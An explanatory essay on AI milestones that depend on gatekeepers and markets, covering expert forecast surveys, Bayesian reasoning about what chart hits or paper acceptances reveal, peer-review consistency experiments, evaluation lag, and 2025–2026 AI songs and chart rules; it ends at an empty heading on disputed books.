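# AI capability milestones that depend on gatekeepers and markets

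## What is the difference between an AI ability and the success it is judged by?

Researchers, forecasters, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) through milestones, which are stated events taken as signs of how far the technology has come. A laboratory can check some milestones itself, for instance by timing a robot folding laundry and comparing it with a shop employee. Many of the best-known milestones need another party's decision, as when an AI song enters the charts, a publisher takes an AI novel, a journal accepts an AI paper, or a regulator approves a drug that an AI system designed. The person or body that makes the decision, such as an editor, regulator, chart compiler or bank, is a gatekeeper. A milestone is gatekeeper-dependent when a capable system can miss it because a gatekeeper or the market rejects the system or its work.

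A song can be good enough to reach the US Top 40 without reaching it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts, in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated when AI would manage each of 39 tasks. One task was to "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", with the complete song as an audio file. A system could do this by producing a song as catchy and as well produced as anything in this week's chart. If the task were instead to produce a song that does reach the Top 40, the same system would fail if the lab never released the song, if hardly anyone heard it, or if the chart compiler refused music made by machines.

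The survey's literary task was to produce a work of fiction, long or short, that was "good enough" to become a *New York Times* bestseller. When Grace and colleagues plotted the forecasts, they shortened the two tasks to "Top 40 Pop Song" and "NYT best-selling fiction". Both labels omit "good enough", so a reader who sees only the plot could easily take it for a forecast of sales.

Other tasks on the list also use a gatekeeper's standard but don't depend on the gatekeeper's verdict. The theorems must be "publishable in top mathematics journals today", the machine learning paper must be good enough that a leading conference "could" accept it, and the poker must be good enough to win the World Series of Poker, which a good enough player can still lose because of bad cards. Another music task, which doesn't depend on the charts, is to produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from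 a new one by Taylor Swift. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes a similar scenario from the institute, in which humans "would blindly judge" a three-minute song "to be of equal quality" to a current major-label release. A panel of listeners could settle this in an afternoon with a blind comparison, a test in which the judges do not know which work came from a machine.

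Whether a song is "good enough to reach the Top 40" is harder to settle. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a song might be good enough for an audience that believes a person wrote it but not for one that knows an AI did. Respondents have to choose which audience to imagine.

### Capability, feasibility, permission and adoption

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it the task, the tools and a fair attempt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills from one AI model to another, puts the idea in a formula. Take a model $M$, a range of queries $Q$, a range of prompts $P_M$ that suit the model, and a score $m$ for how well the model does on a query $q$ with a prompt $p$. The model has the capability if

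$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\big[\,m(M; q, p)\,\big] \geq \tau .$$

The formula requires the average score over many queries and prompts to stay significantly above a baseline $\tau$, even when the phrasing changes slightly. Averaging distinguishes a capability from a lucky result, so a system that produced one hit and ten thousand duds would meet a chart milestone but fail the formula.

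A single failure, like a single success, proves little about a model's ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and calls one failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis. The model may have failed because its output varies randomly between runs, because the question was ambiguous, or because the scoring software misread the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through more training. A fair test must include a serious effort to bring out latent capabilities, or the tester will mistake them for absent ones.

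Feasibility is whether AI could do a task if someone chose to build and run the system. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year if it chose to, and to ignore whether any lab would choose to. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave respondents the same definition, so the two years' forecasts share a standard. Feasibility in this sense describes the state of the field, rather than the capability of a particular system. A task can be feasible when no existing system does it, because the imagined lab has most of a year to build one. A feasible task may also be expensive or not widely available, since the test is what one of the richest labs could do. A small record company might not be able to afford it for years.

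For their broadest questions, about machines that outperform people at every task or in every occupation, the surveyors added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also told respondents to leave out anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not be allowed to serve. Respondents put the automation of all occupations about 70 years later than machine superiority at all tasks, which is odd, since occupations consist largely of tasks. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several possible reasons for the gap, one of which is that some respondents read the question about occupations as requiring actual adoption, despite its wording.

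Permission is a gatekeeper's consent, either for a system to operate (a driverless car on public roads) or for its output to be accepted (a song in a chart, a paper in a journal). A gatekeeper can refuse capable systems and admit weak ones, so permission is at best indirect evidence of capability.

Adoption is the actual use of a system by people or organisations, which takes more than a decision to buy it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, which divides adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. On that account, most failures come in the last two stages, after the organisation has decided to adopt. The paper also cites a framework from management research in which a better technology does worse in an unprepared organisation than an inferior technology does in a prepared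 one. Even wide use need not bring benefits in proportion to ability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes capability as technological potential and warns against confusing it with productivity, welfare or social value.

The adoption lag is the time between a system being able to do something and its approval or wide use, and it varies a lot between fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five additional years before hospitals use them widely.

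### Five steps from ability to a recorded success

Suppose a system has the capability. Five more things have to happen before anyone can record a success.

1. Someone tries. A lab, an artist or a company has to want the result enough to set the system to work on it and to put the product forward. The survey's definition of "feasible" removes this step on purpose.
2. The system has access. A songwriting model needs a route to the streaming services, and a diagnostic model needs patients' scans and a place in the hospital's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small and medium enterprises, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, the computing infrastructure or the money to connect AI to what they do.
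3. A gatekeeper admits the result: the chart compiler accepts the entry, the editor sends the paper to reviewers, the regulator grants the licence.
4. Buyers or judges want it. Eligibility for a chart brings no listeners by itself, and a paper that reaches the reviewers can still fail to interest them.
5. Time passes. Trials run, reviewers read, sales add up. If the milestone carries a deadline, all of this has to finish before it.

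The order can change (a song finds its listeners before the compiler counts them), but a miss anywhere is a miss overall. The chance that an able system gets a recorded success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{able}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{wanted}) \times P(\text{in time}),$$

where each factor is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones went well. Put every factor at 80%, purely for illustration, and the product is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A system that can certainly do the job would then miss the milestone two times in three, though no single obstacle looks serious.

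Forecasters disagree about whether the later factors will stay the same as systems improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "slow diffusion" position, according to which regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable systems become. The rival view is that very capable systems could solve their own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job, so past rates of adoption would be of little use to forecasters. The review does not settle the question and suggests that an answer may have to wait for systems far more capable than today's.

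The rival view is most convincing about access. An AI system that can install itself, convert a company's old records and train the staff removes much of the work of the second step. The view is less convincing about a gatekeeper who objects to machine work as such, because improving a song doesn't change the fact that a machine made it. How far ability can raise a factor therefore depends on the kind of obstacle.

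### Four kinds of gate

Some gates are admission rules, which determine who or what may enter. The Australian Recording Industry Association rewrote its chart code in August 2026 to exclude wholly AI-generated tracks, as TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia* (2026) reported. Eligibility under such a rule depends on a work's origin, so improving the work doesn't help. It can get in only if a person is involved in making it or the use of AI is hidden.

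Legal approval is different because it usually requires evidence about the product, which a better product can supply. Approval still takes time, however good the product is. In the standard example, a medical AI system may read scans as well as a doctor in a research setting, but a hospital still has to wait for the regulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a period of three to five years, which covers approval, fitting the system into clinical work, and training physicians.

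At a scientific conference, expert reviewers decide whether a machine learning paper is sound and interesting enough to accept. Of the four kinds of gate, expert judgement is the most closely tied to ability, because reviewers are supposed to assess a paper's quality. They can still disagree with one another, or mark a paper down once they learn that a machine wrote it.

Consumer demand depends on individual buyers rather than an official's decision. A bestseller list counts purchases, which reflect the book's quality but also its cover, its author's name and whether a friend mentioned it. Occasionally, demand makes a work successful without the approval of other gatekeepers. In August 2023, Oliver Anthony's "Rich Men North of Richmond" entered the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, at number one without the usual record-label deal. Pager and Priest, writing in a New York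 University law journal, note that no artist without earlier chart history had previously debuted at number one.

A single milestone can depend on several conditions. To reach the Australian charts, an AI song must meet an admission rule as well as appeal to the public, and popularity would not exempt it from the rule.

### Potential rather than deployment

The same problem arises for the largest milestone in the field, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI or something near it and derived six principles that any definition should meet. The fourth is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system that demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required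 level should count as AGI, whether or not anyone has released it.

Their illustration has the same structure as the two songs. One could define AGI by the share of human labour that machines have replaced, or by whether machines are capable of replacing it. The first definition requires employers to deploy the machines, and deployment faces non-technical hurdles, namely legal, social, ethical and safety concerns. Morris and colleagues find this weakness in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is an attractive measure because people already track it, but a system has to be in use before it earns anything, and legal, ethical or social obstacles might keep a capable system from ever being used.

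The fifth principle, "Focus on Ecological Validity", counterbalances the fourth. Morris and colleagues want the tests to resemble real tasks that people value, in the arts and in social life as well as in the economy, even if that means giving up measures that are easier to automate. The two principles are compatible, but in practice they conflict because people tend to put gatekeepers around the things they value, as when they license doctors, review proofs and rank songs. A test that leaves out the gatekeeper needs another way to judge the result. "Good enough to reach the US Top 40" is a compromise between the two principles. It keeps the chart's standard, but someone else has to decide whether a given song meets it.

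## How much does a success or a failure reveal about ability?

A capable system with an 80% chance at each of five steps misses its milestone about two times in three. That calculation goes from ability to result, but people who follow AI usually have to infer a system's ability from a result, such as whether an AI song has charted.

Let $A$ stand for "the system is capable", $a$ for the probability of $A$, and $g$ for the product of the five steps' chances, which is the chance that a capable system succeeds. Every chance in $g$ assumes ability. The gatekeeper's, for instance, is the chance of admitting work that a capable system made, which may differ a good deal from the gatekeeper's overall acceptance rate. The probability that a system is capable and also gets a recorded success is

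$$P(A)\times P(\text{success}\mid A) = a\times g.$$

Someone who sees only results can estimate only the product of $a$, the share of systems that are capable, and $g$, the share of capable systems that get through. Suppose that 8% of the systems in some class reach a milestone that no incapable system could reach. It could be that 80% of the systems are capable and one in ten of those gets through, or that only 10% are capable and eight in ten of those get through. Counting more systems would make the 8% figure more precise but wouldn't separate $a$ from $g$. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, however, at least 8% of the systems must be capable.

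If incapable systems sometimes succeed, through luck, novelty or a careless gatekeeper, the success rate no longer gives even a minimum for the share of systems that are capable. If that share is $a$, and capable and incapable systems succeed with probabilities $g$ and $f$, the overall success rate is $ag + (1-a)f$, which has three unknowns.

Ecologists have the same problem. When a surveyor finds no toads at a pond, there may be none, or the surveyor may have missed them. *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species* uses repeat visits to the same sites to estimate presence and detection separately, but repeat visits can't always distinguish the two. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* describes two landscapes. In one, birds occupy half the sites and each visit to an occupied site has an 80% chance of detecting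 them, so over two visits they are detected on neither visit at 52% of all sites, on one visit at 16%, and on both at 32%. In the other, birds occupy 80% of the sites, but detection is nearly certain at some and nearly impossible at others. Two visits per site give almost the same record, because the occupied sites where detection nearly always fails look empty. Similarly, repeatedly submitting a song to a chart that bans AI songs provides no information about the song.

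### A hit, a miss and a ban

Someone who can roughly estimate how probable a result would be if a claim were true, and if it were false, can use Bayes' rule to update their confidence in the claim. The rule multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second.

Start at 50% that a music system is capable of chart-standard songs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a capable system gets a song into the chart in a given year with probability 20%, and an incapable one with probability 1%. Then

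$$P(A\mid \text{hit}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.20}{0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0.01}\approx 0.95, \qquad P(A\mid \text{no hit}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.99}\approx 0.45.$$

A hit raises the estimated probability that a system is capable from 50% to about 95%, because a capable system is 20 times more likely to have one than an incapable system. A year without a hit lowers the estimate only to about 45%, because both kinds of system usually go a year without one. If the chart bans AI songs and enforces the ban, neither kind can have a hit, so a year without one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 50%.

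The asymmetry between success and failure depends on the gatekeeper or market. If a capable system charted 90% of the time, a year without a hit would cut the estimated probability that the system is capable to 9%. If incapable systems charted 10% of the time because of their novelty, a hit would raise the initial estimate only to 67%.

Repeated misses are stronger evidence against ability than a single miss. Ten years without a hit would lower the estimate to 11% if each year is an independent trial and the chart is open to machine-made songs. But if the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the chart's compiler refuses such songs without saying so, the same ten years lower the estimate only to 37%, because a hidden refusal would explain the lack of hits just as well as a lack of ability would.

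### How many attempts lie behind a success

The 20% and the 1% were chances per year, and a system might make one attempt in a year or a hundred thousand. Suppose each song from a stronger system has a 0.001 chance of charting, and each song from a weaker one has a 0.0001 chance. If each system releases one song, the stronger system is ten times as likely to have a hit. Over $n$ independent attempts, each with chance $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$, so this tenfold advantage shrinks as $n$ grows.

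| Attempts | At least one success, stronger system | At least one success, weaker system | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that the system is the stronger one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 | 50% |

After 10,000 attempts, the stronger system is only about 1.6 times as likely as the weaker one to have produced at least one charting song. The number of hits would be far more informative. The stronger system should have about ten and the weaker one about one, so exactly one hit is about 800 times as likely from the weaker system. A charting song can therefore be evidence of a system's ability or strong evidence against it, depending on how many other songs failed.

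News reports rarely say how many attempts preceded a success, and AI makes it easier to make many. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describe rising concern about people who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, and they say generative AI makes the problem worse. Another large machine learning conference, NeurIPS, ran an AI-text detector called Pangram over submissions to its track for position papers. In 2025, 28.5% of 536 papers scored at least 50% on the detector; in 2026, 70.5% of 971 did. None of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT came out scored that high. The number of high-scoring papers rose from about 150 to about 685, so an acceptance from that group in 2026 came out of more than four times as many attempts. A laboratory that announces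 that a workshop has accepted an AI-written paper should therefore say how many it submitted.

### The same papers before two committees

The chance that a gatekeeper will accept good work is usually a guess, because editors and chart compilers rarely judge the same thing twice. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran as programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They picked a tenth of the submissions at random, assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers, and randomly split the reviewers between two copies of it. Each copy had its own area chair, who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. The committees didn't know that a second copy existed. Submitters learned of it just before the reviews came out, and had to answer each set separately.

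At that point 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. Both committees recommended accepting 99 of them, and they disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

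Many of the splits were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline verdicts as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. They also asked the chairs on split papers to look at the other committee's reviews. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the replies and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. The experiment may exaggerate the noise a little, since some authors wrote careful responses only for the copy with the higher scores.

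A paper accepted by one committee was about 3.3 times as likely to be accepted by the other as a paper the first had rejected (49.4% against 14.9%), so a verdict is evidence about the paper. The committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights", and agreed on three. A paper chosen by one committee had an 11% chance of being chosen by the other, compared with about 3% for a paper the first had passed over. Being chosen is therefore still some evidence about a paper, but being passed over is almost none, because nearly every paper is passed over. Milestones that require a prize or a number-one record have the same property, and they attract the most attention.

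An earlier run of the experiment, in 2014, gave similar results, with the committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran it, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Seven years after the experiment, they compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with the papers' citations and found no significant correlation. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the conference identified poor papers well but good ones badly. Citations are a rough measure of merit, but this evidence suggests that rejection of a paper with middling scores reveals little about whether the work was good.

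Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. The experiments measure whether a second committee would reach the same decision, so they would not detect a bias that both committees share, such as a dislike of machine-written prose.

A much older experiment suggests how strong such a bias can be. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented, low-status ones. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. The reviewers had also changed, so the result mixes bias with ordinary noise, and nine articles is a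 very small sample.

### The same songs in eight markets

For consumer demand, the closest equivalent to a second committee is a separate group of consumers choosing among the same products. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several such groups in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

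The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts, where people chose independently. In the eight worlds, better songs did better on average, but the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were also more popular in these worlds than in the independent group, and unpopular songs were less popular.

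A second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, which made the leading songs more obvious to visitors. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds increased. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a song that got an early lead could come to dominate the market.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study, describes a market with 12,207 participants in which the experimenters misled visitors by inverting the popularity ranking. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

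Unlike the experimental market, real music markets have advertising, critics, radio and famous names. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger there, which would make success even less predictable. If an AI song misses the chart, nobody can check how it would have done under the same conditions a second time, as the experiment could by comparing parallel worlds. If it succeeds, its success will seem inevitable in hindsight. For the Bayes example, the experiment supports giving a capable system a low chance of a hit and a poor system an even lower one, so a hit is stronger evidence of ability than a miss is of its absence.

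### Old systems in new records

Averaging over many cases removes noise but not delay. If every system's success is recorded a time $L$ after the system is completed, the record at time $t$ describes the ability of systems completed at time $t-L$. The lag for medical AI is typically four years, so the systems that reach wide use in hospitals in December 2026 matched doctors in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new. Drugs can take longer. If an ability doubles every six months, a lag of only 18 months would make the record understate its current level by a factor of eight.

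If studies lag behind model releases by a fixed amount, they show progress late but at the right speed. If the lag grows, they also make progress look slower than it is. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a medical study to the study's publication. The mean rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026, or by roughly one month every quarter. For every three months that passed, the newest model in a typical study was therefore only about two months newer, and anyone who judged progress from these studies would have underestimated its speed.

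Most of the delay in publishing comparisons of language models seems to arise before journals receive the manuscripts. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 such publications. By 2026, 97% of those on models with an identifiable successor appeared after the successor's release. Among the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release and had usable submission dates, 80.6% reached the journal after that release, so faster review could not have made them timely.

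Researchers' choice of model matters too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial tested a model 21 months old, and the median preprint one three months old. Trials take longer to run, but the gap came mainly from trials of discontinued models. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested discontinued models, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of models still under active development, the difference vanished, although only 22 of these were trials.

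A study's use of old models matters most when it reports a failure. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer most of the test dates, and the gap was smaller, at 3.52 points, in the 746 papers that gave one. Around half of the abstracts they audited still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A finding that "AI cannot do this" may therefore describe a cheap model that its maker has since replaced.

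### Rules that change because of AI

An observer who compares this year's successes with last year's has to assume that the gatekeepers' rules have stayed the same. AI gives gatekeepers reasons to change them. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, it updated its submission limit to two new papers per submitter per month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice with AI tools should be.

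Contaldi (2026) used the monthly counts to look for an effect of AI agents but left out October, partly because the month was incomplete and partly because it was the first under the limit. Until September, the count measured how many papers people wanted to post, but since October it has also depended on how many the limit allows, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

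A change in how a gate measures quality is harder to spot than a limit. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 40,458 papers under review for its 2027 meeting, up from 18,791 the year before. The 2027 ratings had four levels instead of six, and by early November each paper had about three reviews instead of about four. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to the first-round ratings and simulated the selection. They defined a paper's quality as what its reviewers' judgements have in common. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023, 17% in 2026 and 25% in 2027. If a laboratory's system had consistently written papers of that quality, its rejection rate would have risen by nearly half between 2026 and 2027 without any change in the system.

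Arbuzov and colleagues separated the causes by rebuilding the 2026 conference in the model and changing one thing at a time. The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell by 5.4 percentage points between the two years. Noisier reviewing accounted for 0.7 points, and the coarser scale and missing reviews for the other 4.7. There were so few possible average scores that about a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the acceptance line. Final decisions, which are made after the authors respond and the reviewers confer, may have been less affected. Huang (*The Review Lottery*, 2026) used ICLR scores and decisions from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, and found no robust trend, but those data end before the 2027 changes.

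A record of successes is most misleading when gatekeepers become stricter because AI is succeeding. Suppose that over three years the share of music systems capable of chart-standard songs rises from 20% to 80%, while worried chart compilers cut a capable system's chance of charting from 40% to 10%. If only capable systems can chart, 8% of systems chart at both the start and the end, so the chart history shows no progress even though most systems can now produce chart-standard songs. An observer can just as easily make the opposite error when a compiler lifts a ban, and mistake a sudden run of AI hits for a jump in ability when the systems may have been good enough for years.

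## What happened when AI songs and novels met charts, publishers and readers?

In November 2025, the AI song "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, needed only a few thousand sales to top Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which ranks country songs by paid downloads. Particle.news' *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales* cites about 2,500 copies, based on data from Luminate, which supplies Billboard's figures. Taste of Country gives 3,000 and remarks that anyone with a small line of credit could buy that many. Few people still buy downloads, and such numbers are normal for this chart. In August 2025, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), "Miami" by Morgan Wallen, Lil Wayne and Rick Ross reached number one with 4,000.

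A weak system could reach 3,000 sales through curiosity or one determined buyer, so the chart position is only modest evidence of ability. The song had a much larger audience on Spotify, where Good Morning America reported over 3 million streams in less than a month. Billboard has acknowledged that Breaking Rust is an AI act, but the song's credits name a human songwriter, and it is unclear how much of the song was made with AI.

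Another AI act, Xania Monet, had already entered a Billboard radio chart, where the gatekeepers are the people who choose what stations play. Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" appeared at number 30 on the Adult R&B Airplay chart dated 1 November 2025. The Express Tribune's *AI singer breaks Billboard barrier* (2025) names Monet's creator as Telisha Jones, a poet and songwriter from Mississippi who used the music generator Suno. Monet's success is evidence of what Suno can do when a songwriter uses it, which may be much more than it can do with a casual prompt.

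### "I Run" and the Swedish hit

"I Run", by the British dance act HAVEN., spread on TikTok in the autumn of 2025 and reached number 11 on Spotify in the United States and number 25 worldwide, according to rova's *The internet thinks this viral TikTok song is AI generated*. It also made the official charts in New Zealand, at number 33, and in Britain. Official Charts' *I RUN* lists its British position as number 56 on 13 November and number nine in an interim update three days later. Many people expected the song to enter the Hot 100, but Billboard kept it off the chart.

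Billboard gave a legal reason, according to Complex's *HAVEN.'s Viral Track "I Run" Embroiled in Charts Controversy Over AI Speculation*. Streaming services had received dozens of takedown notices, and Billboard reserves the right to remove titles in active copyright disputes. Some listeners had thought the voice was the singer Jorja Smith's. The producers, Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, said they had not referenced Smith's voice, but conceded that they had used "AI-assisted vocal processing" on Walker's. A comment from Donaghue's account, quoted by The Music, described using AI to give "our original vocal a female tone". If so, a person sang the tune and the software changed the sound of the voice. The streams show that listeners accepted the altered voice, but are little evidence of whether AI could have written the song.

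In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to an artist called Jacub, was number one on Spotify's Swedish Top 50 and had over 6.3 million plays. IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the country's official chart, excluded it under a rule against songs that are "mainly AI-generated". Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reports that the journalist Emanuel Karlsten had traced the song through rights records to five listed authors, four of them connected to the Danish music publisher Stellar.

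The song's quality can't be judged from its exclusion from the chart. Its 6.3 million plays are some evidence, but they partly reflect the work of Stellar's staff, whom the company described as experienced songwriters and producers who had spent many late nights on the music and used AI only as an assisting tool. Stellar has an obvious reason to stress the human work, since it wants its song back in the chart, but its record does suggest that the tool wasn't enough by itself. The same team, with one more colleague, had registered a Norwegian song under another artist's name, and that song had about 102,000 streams, roughly a sixtieth of the Swedish hit's total. Stellar also said it had found nearly 100 songs that tried to copy its approach.

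Successes like these come from a huge number of attempts. The streaming service Deezer was receiving close to 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*. These tracks made up more than half of new uploads on peak days but drew only 1–3% of all streams. This comparison makes AI music look worse than it should, because streams also go to decades of older music and most new songs by people attract few listeners too. Still, with about 2.7 million AI tracks arriving each month, a handful of hits could still mean a very low success rate per song.

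### "Like a Prayer" in Australia

The most durable hit was a dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, released by the Australian producer Josh Fawaz. It peaked at number two in May 2026 on what McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, calls the top 20 Australian singles chart. That chart ranks only Australian artists, so reaching number two was easier than it would have been among all songs sold and streamed in Australia. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) listed the song at number four in its sixteenth week, in the edition for the week of 24 August. The song was popular by other measures too, with four weeks at the top of the national airplay chart and more than 38 million Spotify streams, according to The Music Network.

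Listeners had shown decades earlier that they liked the tune and the words, so the record's success is good evidence that a pop record with a generated voice can succeed, but almost no evidence that AI can compose a pop song.

For much of its run, the song's credits did not mention AI. Fawaz added the generated vocals and drums to the credits after an investigation by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which allowed a rough before-and-after test of whether the disclosure would put people off. *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*, published by The Music, reported that the three major pop networks were still playing the song more than a week later, and that it held third place on that week's radio chart with more plays than before. The controversy also gave the song publicity, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the disclosure, but any aversion to machine vocals was too weak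 to take the song off the air.

"Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, released in June 2026, is harder to classify. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* calls it the first AI record to reach number 58 on the Hot 100, its peak position, and asserts that AI played the main part in it. XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* reports that Fenix Flexin says otherwise. Nobody can count the record for or against AI unless someone establishes how the producer made it.

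### The chart rules of July and August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the record companies wanted a common policy. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, lists the companies behind the proposal, which included Sony, Universal, Warner and independents such as Concord and Partisan. On 30 July IFPI (2026), the body that represents the recording industry worldwide, adopted it. Compilers must leave out a recording developed with generative AI if they have reason to believe that it fails any of six conditions:

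- The AI service is authorised and lawful.
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concern about manipulated streams or charts.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
- Its release does not breach the AI service's own terms.
- Streaming services and other outlets signal the use of AI to consumers where laws or industry standards require it.

None of the conditions concerns the quality of the music. IFPI immediately applied them to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and began working with more than 20 national programmes, including those of Germany, France and South Korea. IFPI's list of these programmes does not include the United States or Britain. AI-generated songs can still chart in the United States, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026),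 though Billboard has committed to identifying them.

ARIA (2026) announced its version on 25 August, for the chart dated 31 August. Under ARIA's definitions, a recording is "AI-generated" if AI performs the lead vocal or a key instrument, or if the whole track is produced from prompts. AI backing vocals behind a human lead singer, AI mastering and AI drum machines don't make a recording ineligible. McGuirk writes that eligible songs must come from legal AI services, but Music Business Worldwide found that ARIA had left that test out of the chart code for the time being, and ARIA's announcement doesn't include it.

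ARIA found that Fawaz's record fails the new test. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* reports that ARIA based this finding on "information provided by the artist", so a producer who withheld that information might have stayed in the chart. ARIA can also remove a recording retrospectively, adjust past chart positions and ask for a number-one award back, so a chart position used to date an AI milestone may later change.

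Songwriting is much harder to police than singing. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece published before the Australian announcement, objected that the new labels and chart rules examined the recording and ignored AI-assisted writing. ARIA does expect humans to have written the song, according to its statement as quoted by McGuirk. But a chart compiler who hears a person singing has no obvious way to tell whether AI wrote the words. The charts may therefore come to include songs that AI largely wrote and people performed, and would officially list them as human successes.

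### Three disputed books

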